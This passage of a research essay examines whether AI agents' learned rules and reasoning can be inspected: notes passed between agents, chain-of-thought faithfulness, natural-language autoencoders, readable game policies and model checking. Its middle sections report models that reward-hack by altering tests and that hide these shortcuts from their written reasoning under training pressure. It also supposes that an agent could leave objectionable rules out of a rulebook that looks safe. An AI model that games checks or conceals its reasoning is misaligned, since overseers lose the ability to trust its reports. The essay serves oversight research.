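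- **The agent stated a rule that does not drive its behaviour.** It wrote that the lamps show the settings, but chose its own settings in some other way.

A rule graded "absent" may be one that the agent never found or one that it found but left out of its note. Liu separated these cases by changing what the note's writer could see. In the basic version, eight agents play one life each, and each receives only the previous agent's note before playing and writing a new one for the next agent. For comparison, a single agent plays eight lives and remembers everything.

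All six models learned less in the chain than when a single agent kept its full history. With notes instead, they lost between 19% and 48% of what they gained from having that history. After eight lives, a chain had usually reached the level a single agent reached after about four. GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal in 57% of the later lives in a chain, compared with 74% when one agent remembered everything.

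Liu then ran two more versions on the ten worlds where each of three models lost the most. GPT-6.1 Sol had these average scores in lives five to eight:

| What the player knows about earlier lives | What the writer of the note can read | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The complete record of every life so far | 3.47 |
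| The complete record | No note | 4.29 |
| Everything, because one agent plays every life | No note | 4.24 |

The last two scores are almost the same, so replacing the agent did not noticeably lower the score. The total loss was 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks, and letting the writer read the full record recovered 1.82 of them, or 70%. It recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing the worlds with the largest losses may have made the benefit look bigger than it usually is. Across all 56 worlds, the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%.

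The notes also improved when the writer could read the full record. In the 12 worlds that Liu graded for GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of facts that its later notes stated correctly rose from 24% to 47%. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 40% to 54% in nine worlds.

This suggests that the agents had usually not found the missing rules. If the main problem had been a lack of space, the record would not have helped, since the limit was still 300 characters. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol 1,500 characters as well as the record made no further difference. Asking writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open, did not help much either. An agent sees only a few lamp patterns during one life in the dial world, so it may have no way of knowing that the lamps matter. It leaves them out of its note, and the next agent sees a few different patterns with nothing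 to compare them to.

In the ordinary chains, 89% of the facts that GPT-6.1 Sol stated correctly in one note were still correct in the next, but only 14% of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next. Wrong statements were rare, but 60% of them were repeated in the next note and only 16% were corrected. Liu mentions an earlier study in which chains of people, each leaving a message for the next, learned about as fast as individuals playing alone. But those players met the same situation again, so they could pass on a route as well as a rule.

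Agents probably left out some rules they had found, too. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol had the full record, its notes stated only about half of the facts, and a player who read a note scored 0.82 marks less than a player who read the record. Part of that difference could come from rules the writer knew but omitted, or from rules the writer missed and the player with the record worked out, and the scores don't show which. Wording also matters. Several of the designer's notes stated every rule but failed the check until Liu reworded them.

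Someone who reads an agent's notes to learn about its environment should therefore be careful with gaps in them, especially if the agent writes each note from the last one. They should also be careful with confident statements about difficult worlds. In the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol's notes lost the most, 65% of the claims in its later notes described a single life, 18% were false and 16% were true general rules. Grading the notes only against the list of facts would understate this problem, because a note can include a made-up rule that contradicts none of the real ones.

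### A correct note from an agent that does something else

The grader in Liu's study never sees how the agent played, so a true statement counts as right even if the agent did not use it while playing. For example, an agent might write that the lamps show the dial settings but play by copying the settings that worked in its previous life.

Liu shows that a written rule can change the behaviour of an agent that reads it. With the designer's note, all six models scored at least 4.61 out of 5, and without any note none scored more than 2.21. But a written rule doesn't always help in harder cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Some prompts included a correct method, which was to assume that the answer is yes, read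 from left to right and change the answer to no at the first counterexample. These instructions improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The model could have repeated the rule perfectly, and an inspector who relied on that would have wrongly expected it to handle sequences of any length.

It is harder to find out whether a model uses a rule it worked out itself. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) compared how well models stated the hidden rules of text games with how efficiently they played. The rank correlation was 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, and 0.85 for people, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. So models that state the rules better also tend to play better, but the connection is weaker than in people. Models can sometimes succeed without working out a rule, by finding a similar example among those they have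 seen.

Even a high correlation between how well models explain and how well they play would not show that they use their explanations to play, because a more capable model may be better at both. A stronger test would check whether the agent follows its stated rule or a rival one in situations where the two lead to different actions, as with the spare keys in the grid.

Models can also learn a regularity without being able to state it. *RuleForge* (2026) trained several models to recognise hidden visual rules and then tested them in two ways. They had to pick the rule from a list, or explain it in their own words. These are the results for one small model, InternVL3.5-2B, before training and after the second of its training stages:

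| | Picked the right rule | Explained the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rules, before training | 33% | 4% |
| Familiar rules, after training | 80% | 19% |
| New combinations of rules, before training | 35% | 1% |
| New combinations of rules, after training | 67% | 1% |

After training, the model picked the right rule for new combinations nearly twice as often, but its ability to explain them barely changed. GPT-6 Sol, which did not receive this training, picked the right rule for 84% of the new combinations and explained only 5%. Some gap is expected, because a model choosing from a list is given the wording and can guess. Still, a model's failure to state a rule is weak evidence that it hasn't learned one, and asking only for explanations would have missed most of what these models had learned from training.

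### When training changes what a model admits

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, called the *chain of thought*, to try to learn why a model did something. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether the text reveals what drove the answer and found that it does not always do so.

Training can make this worse. A common problem is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score with a shortcut that doesn't do what its developers wanted. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that they always pass. A reader can catch this if the model writes "I will change the tests". Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written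 reasoning.

According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. Someone who counted those words would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

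In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from comparing two runs.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar mismatch in open models that learned to cheat during training. Some runs included a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting too far from how it wrote before training. In those runs, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the task. This is likely because the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the model would have written before training, while the reward changed the final answer.

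These statements are about single decisions, not general rules, but a rulebook could have the same problem. If developers reward an agent for a rulebook that looks safe, it may learn to leave out the rules they would object to, even if it still acts on them. Checking each remaining rule against the environment would not reveal the omission. An inspector would have to compare the rulebook with the agent's actions, or look for the missing rule inside the model.

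### Turning internal activity into sentences

A recent method produces English descriptions directly from a model's internal activity, so it does not depend on what the model chooses to report. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested on three Claude models. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

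1. Researchers record the activity in one layer of the original model at one point in a text. This gives a long list of numbers.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives the numbers and writes a description in English.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones.

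If the first two numbers were 3 and 1 and the reconstructor produced 2 and 1.5, the squared differences would add 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 to the error. Nobody has to supply a correct description. The idea is that if another model can rebuild the numbers from a description, the description must contain useful information about the activity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable unless both copies first learned from examples that pair a list of numbers with a summary, written by Claude, of the preceding text. The descriptions therefore begin as summaries of what the model has just read, which may differ from what it is about to do.

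The descriptions are easy to read, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found them informative. But they also contain false claims about the text, and further training did not make these less frequent, partly because the error measure can miss them. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the agent is holding a brass key" when the text mentions only a key. If the reconstructor ignores the word "brass", the mistake does not increase the error, so training does not discourage it.

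Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do, but also adds unsupported details. Chen argues that part of the problem is asking the reconstructor for a single best guess, because two different descriptions can then get the same score. In a made-up example with only one number to recover, one description fits situations where the number is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Another fits situations where it is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the score doesn't reward the verbalizer for telling the two situations apart.

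Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activity that would fit a description. In the invented case, it would give the second description credit for predicting that the number is usually 0. In tests on three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the improvement in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported details.

Each description covers one moment, so it is not yet a rule. In the dial world, a description might be "the model is comparing the lamps with the dials". This would be evidence of a rule only if the same pattern appeared in many situations and predicted how the agent sets the dials. But even one description can cast doubt on an agent's account of itself, for instance if the agent claims to have read the lamps while the description mentions only the settings from its last life.

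Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions help with this kind of inspection. In their tasks, an inspector has to uncover knowledge that a model has not revealed, work out whether a hint misled it, or detect when it silently makes something up. Using activity from several layers and points in the text improved the results, and other changes reduced the number of false claims. Performance improved on every task early in training but later got worse on some, so the autoencoder with the most training may not be the best at exposing a false account.

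## What inspection of readable rules has revealed, and whether it scales

*Pong* provides a clear example of an error that people found by reading an agent's rules. In this game, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and each scores when the other misses. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose actions in steps that a person can follow:

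1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns by trial and reward to choose actions using this information. The researchers then distil it into a decision tree, which plays in its place.

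The tree itself plays the game, so anyone who reads it is reading the policy, even if the tree doesn't closely match the network.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues found that the tree chose its moves using the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This makes sense because the game keeps the opponent's paddle level with the ball, with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 0.996, so an agent that lines up with the opponent is nearly always lined up with the ball too. The researchers suggest that the paddle may even be the more reliable guide, since the ball flickers.

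The researchers had also used importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, to examine agents that learn directly from the screen image. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly. A map can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent is using it to find the ball.

In the ordinary game, the tree scored an average of 17.2 and an image-based network 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a person and −20.7 for random play. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, although it still played, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. The unfamiliar screen could have confused the agents, so a second test is more convincing. The opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after each return, so its paddle no longer showed where the ball was, and performance dropped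 again.

Reading the tree suggested what to test, but it could not prove anything about the image-based network, because the two are different agents.

To repair the error, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could play when the opponent was invisible. They also describe a narrower repair that would remove only the distance between the paddles, which an image-based network does not have as a separate entry to delete.

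### Kangaroo, and what people had supplied

In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The tree makes this easy to see, but watching the agent play would too. The agent had learned correctly how to score, and the problem was that the reward did not match the purpose of the game.

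Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving along each floor in the right direction and for climbing. The new agents completed the level and scored 4,050 on average, up from 2,777. Readable concepts make rewards like this easy to write, but the rewards can still teach the wrong behavior. In *Skiing*, an extra reward based on the distance to the next two flags taught the agent to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

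People supplied much of what made these agents readable. The program that listed the objects read them almost perfectly from the game's memory, so the agents did not have to recognise anything in an image. People also chose the relations between objects. When the researchers removed these relations, the trees did worse on six of the nine games tested, while networks given the same objects did noticeably worse on only one. A network can work out the distance between two objects from their positions, but a tree that checks one number at a time needs many tests to approximate "is the ball above the paddle?", and a person would find those tests much harder to interpret.

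The list of objects also limits what the rules can express. For example, it has no way to describe the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

### Readable inputs do not prevent errors

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar errors across many Atari games. They couldn't edit the games' source code, so they changed values in memory during play. Most of their changes make a game easier. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change stops all the cars. In *Frostbite*, another lines up the floating blocks of ice and holds them still.

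People coped well with these changes. In an online study with over 120 participants, each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a changed version. Average scores were higher on the changed version for 13 games and lower for two. Agents that learned from images mostly did worse on the changed versions. Even IMPALA, which declined least, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

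Agents with object-level inputs did better. Colour changes hardly affected them, and decision-tree agents like those in the Pong study lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops for every type of object-level agent.

A readable list of objects and relations does not stop an agent from learning a shortcut, because training reinforces whatever earns points, and "the opponent's height" is just as readable as "the ball's height". The advantage is that a person can find the error. Suppose a *Freeway* agent had the rule "wait while there is a car close by in the next lane". This would work in moving traffic but leave the chicken waiting forever beside a parked car. A reader could notice the problem before any car stopped. Blüml and colleagues measured scores, which do not show how many of the failures a reader would have caught.

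### Editing a rule

People can also correct a readable rule directly. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) distills networks into short Python programs. Each test in a program can compare two quantities, so a single line can check whether the ball is above the paddle.

One of the six tests in the researchers' Pong program used the opponent's vertical position. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test, without further training. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped when the opponent stood still.

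In *Seaquest*, the player controls a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the agent earns its reward for destroying enemies. The program therefore collected divers without bringing them to the surface. The researchers added one line at the start:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

This sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver on board. It saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

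A reader can predict some effects of this edit without running the program. Because the new line comes first and determines the action, a submarine carrying a diver will never dodge sideways or shoot. Whether it still reaches the surface depends on where the enemies are, so checking that requires running the program.

Short programs with 64 nodes matched the original networks on six of eight Atari games but failed to control two simulated robots, a walker and a hopper. In *Tennis*, a pair of 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better than a single 64-node program.

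### Proving that a rule set is safe

Running an edited program shows what happens only in the situations someone tries, but *model checking* can cover every state that a set of rules allows. A model checker works through those states and either confirms that a property always holds or returns a series of steps that breaks it.

In this invented example, a corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with lava in cell 4. The agent starts in cell 1 and follows the first two rules below. The other two are its world model.

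```
choose(right) :- at(C), not lava(C+1).
choose(left)  :- at(C), lava(C+1).
next: at(C+1) :- at(C), choose(right).
next: at(C-1) :- at(C), choose(left).
```

We want to prove that the agent never enters the lava. The checker starts in cell 1 and follows the rules until it finds no new states:

| Agent's cell | Is there lava to the right? | Choice | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Right | 2 |
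| 2 | No | Right | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | Left | 2 |

The checker has already covered cell 2, so the proof is complete. An agent that follows these rules will never enter cell 4, however long it runs, which no number of trial runs could establish.

The checker can also find mistakes. If cells 1 and 3 contained lava and the agent started in cell 2, it would move away from the lava on its right and into the lava on its left. The checker would return this move as a counterexample, and a reader could see that the second rule doesn't include a check for lava on the left.

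Suppose the real corridor, with lava only in cell 4, has a wet floor, and one in ten steps to the right carries the agent two cells. A slip from cell 2 lands it in the lava. Its rules make it step right from cell 2 repeatedly, and its chance of surviving 20 such steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The proof is still correct about the four rules, but the third rule is not always true of the real corridor.

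*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives a more realistic example. A delivery robot that trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts it has never seen there could hit it. Delgrange wants the checker to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has enough data about them.

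One existing approach, *safe policy improvement*, considers every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it would be an improvement under all of them. In the corridor, an agent that has taken 20 steps to the right without slipping cannot rule out a slip rate of 14%, because at that rate it would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no slips. A cautious checker would therefore not certify the policy. But the method works only if the set of possible models includes slippery floors. Delgrange also notes that these methods need a lot of data and work mainly in small environments.

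### Writing a policy from a readable world model

Zhang and colleagues showed that a coding agent can also use an accurate, readable world model, in this case the source code of games, to write a policy. They then repeated the experiment without the source code. Across 16 tasks, the agent scored higher with the source code on eight, lower on three and the same on five. It succeeded every time on all four grid tasks, including the one with the locked door, both with and without the source code. Access to the source code therefore explains only part of the agent's success. The agent could also learn from playing, and it may already have known these standard test environments.

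The source code helped most where it revealed something that was hard to observe. In a grid with four rooms, it showed that each inner wall has only one doorway. Once the agent had seen a doorway, it could treat the rest of that wall as solid, which cut its average from 34.4 moves to 28.4. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to complete four tasks, and the coding agent had only recordings to learn from. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had completed a task but not which one, whereas the source code defined when each task was complete. When the recordings included few successful examples, policies written with the source code completed all four tasks in 92% of attempts, compared with 3% for policies written without it.

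These policies depend on details that a person might not expect to matter. The programs for the locked-door grid were written for an agent that sees 7 by 7 cells. When Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 5 by 5, the success rate fell from 100% to zero. The coding agent restored it to 100% in one revision, without playing again. In one *StarCraft* battle, however, units with a shorter range of sight won only 4% of the time, and a revision did not help.

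A policy can also be a program without being a set of readable rules. For a simulated running robot, the coding agent fitted a statistical model to recorded movements and used the model to choose actions. A person can read the fitting code, but it contains no general description of when the robot moves which leg.

### The objection from size

A person can read a Pong program with six tests in a minute, but a model of the world in general would be far larger. In the discussion of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the commenter gwern put the objection this way: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." Another participant thought this went too far, because even a small model that recognises handwritten characters is useful. They preferred to say that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple for general intelligence.

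A general model would need facts about the colour of tyres, customs about what to wear and hunches about which method to try on a mathematical problem. If it had a billion rules, a person checking one per minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take more than 8,000 years to read them all. It would also be hard to find an English name for every hunch a great mathematician relies on.

One reply is that engineers already work on large models that perhaps no single person fully understands. They can still find a part of such a model, work out what it does and change it. Examples include the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world; Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics.

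The counterargument is that people designed these systems, dividing the work into parts with clear purposes, naming the parts and writing explanations. A learned model with a billion parts would have no designers to ask, and by the argument from labels, its names might be misleading. The person who offered the simulators as a counterexample accepted in 2022 that automatic programming was still at an early stage. Coding agents have since written complete working models of small games, with functions and names much like those a human programmer would use.

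I think the simulators show that a large model can be readable, because a person can inspect it one part at a time. They do not show that a system can learn a large model with the same structure. The readable world models that agents have learned so far mostly cover single games or small simulated worlds.

### Proposals for large readable world models

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes a process that would compress a large and varied set of data into a world model written in a language people can read, such as Python. The argument goes roughly like this:

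1. People understand complicated things by dividing them into parts, each simple enough to hold in mind. They can understand a body through its organs and an organ through its cells.
2. This works because the world itself has such a structure. Once we know the overall state of a system, its parts tell us little more about one another.
3. The shortest complete description of the world would use this structure, because it would state each shared fact only once.
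4. If we measure length in Python, any unfamiliar concept has to be built from familiar ones in the shortest way possible. Hiding it in a neural network would be expensive because every weight would add to the length.

A reader could then trace any concept's definition back to terms they know. In the lava agent's model, for example, tracing `p5`, "moving into lava", takes only four definitions.

Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models did badly, and Ruthenis attributes this to the difficulty of searching through symbolic structures. Only the final result has to be symbolic, so a neural network could handle some of the intermediate steps.

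Nobody has built this system. Ruthenis divides the problem into three parts. The first is learning an abstraction from many examples of it, and Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. The second is recognising a known abstraction in an unfamiliar form, for which Ruthenis has a concept but no formal definition. The third is sorting raw data into suitable examples, and work on it has barely begun. The first two parts also depend on each other, because the system needs examples to learn an abstraction and needs to know the abstraction to recognise further examples. Ruthenis's optimistic estimate is three to five years.

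The weakest step in the argument is assuming that short programs are readable. *An introduction to modular induction* (2025) has a similar aim but expresses doubt that searching for short Python programs would make a model much easier to interpret. It starts with the easier problem of finding the objects in a world that never changes. The test world is the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells, restricted to patterns that stay the same from one step to the next.

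The first method stores each repeated pattern once and replaces every copy with a reference to it. For example, the beehive pattern has six live cells and fits in a 12-cell rectangle. In a hypothetical case with 100 beehives, storing every rectangle takes 1,200 symbols. Storing one rectangle, plus a label, row and column for each copy, takes 12 + 300 = 312. Patterns can contain other patterns, so the method produces a readable hierarchy of concepts.

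This might work for exact copies, but no two oak trees have their atoms in the same places. The second method therefore stores a typical example of each concept, plus a short program that turns it into each actual instance:

```
cost = K(P) + K(I1|P) + K(I2|P) + ... + the cost of recording each instance
```

Here `K(P)` is the length of the shortest program that produces the typical example P, and `K(I1|P)` is the length of the shortest program that turns P into the first instance. The learner looks for the concepts with the smallest total length.

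The method fails because the shortest solution is a single concept whose only instance is the entire world. One large program can share code between all its parts, so splitting it into separate concepts usually makes the total longer. The essay describes several failed attempts to prevent this. The result is a difficulty for Ruthenis's plan, because the shortest description may well use the world's structure but need not keep it in separate parts that a person can find.

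A commenter on the essay expects hand-built symbolic systems to break down in a large and messy world, and would rather let a network learn as usual and then look for its concepts. The company Guide Labs instead builds interpretability into training. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that this approach worked across a thousandfold range of computing power, and that larger models represented human concepts more clearly. This is evidence that concepts inside a neural network can remain readable as the network grows, but a reader would still lack the rules that connect them.

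Delgrange proposes using formal checks to keep a large world model reliable as it grows. The model would consist of reusable parts, each with a measure of how far to trust it. When an agent meets something new, a language model writes a requirement, such as "deliver the package without hitting anyone", and a small world model in a language that a model checker can read. The checker searches for ways to break the requirement, and the language model uses any counterexamples to revise its work. The agent then acts, collects new data and repeats the process.

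Other researchers have demonstrated some elements of this combination, including learned world models with measured errors and controllers built from parts that a program has checked separately. Delgrange presents the full combination as a goal for future research. It depends on the language model correctly turning what people want into a formal requirement, and on the agent recognizing where its own model is unreliable. Current estimates of that unreliability tend to be overcautious, and often assume that the agent has already explored everywhere or that its data will not change as it learns.
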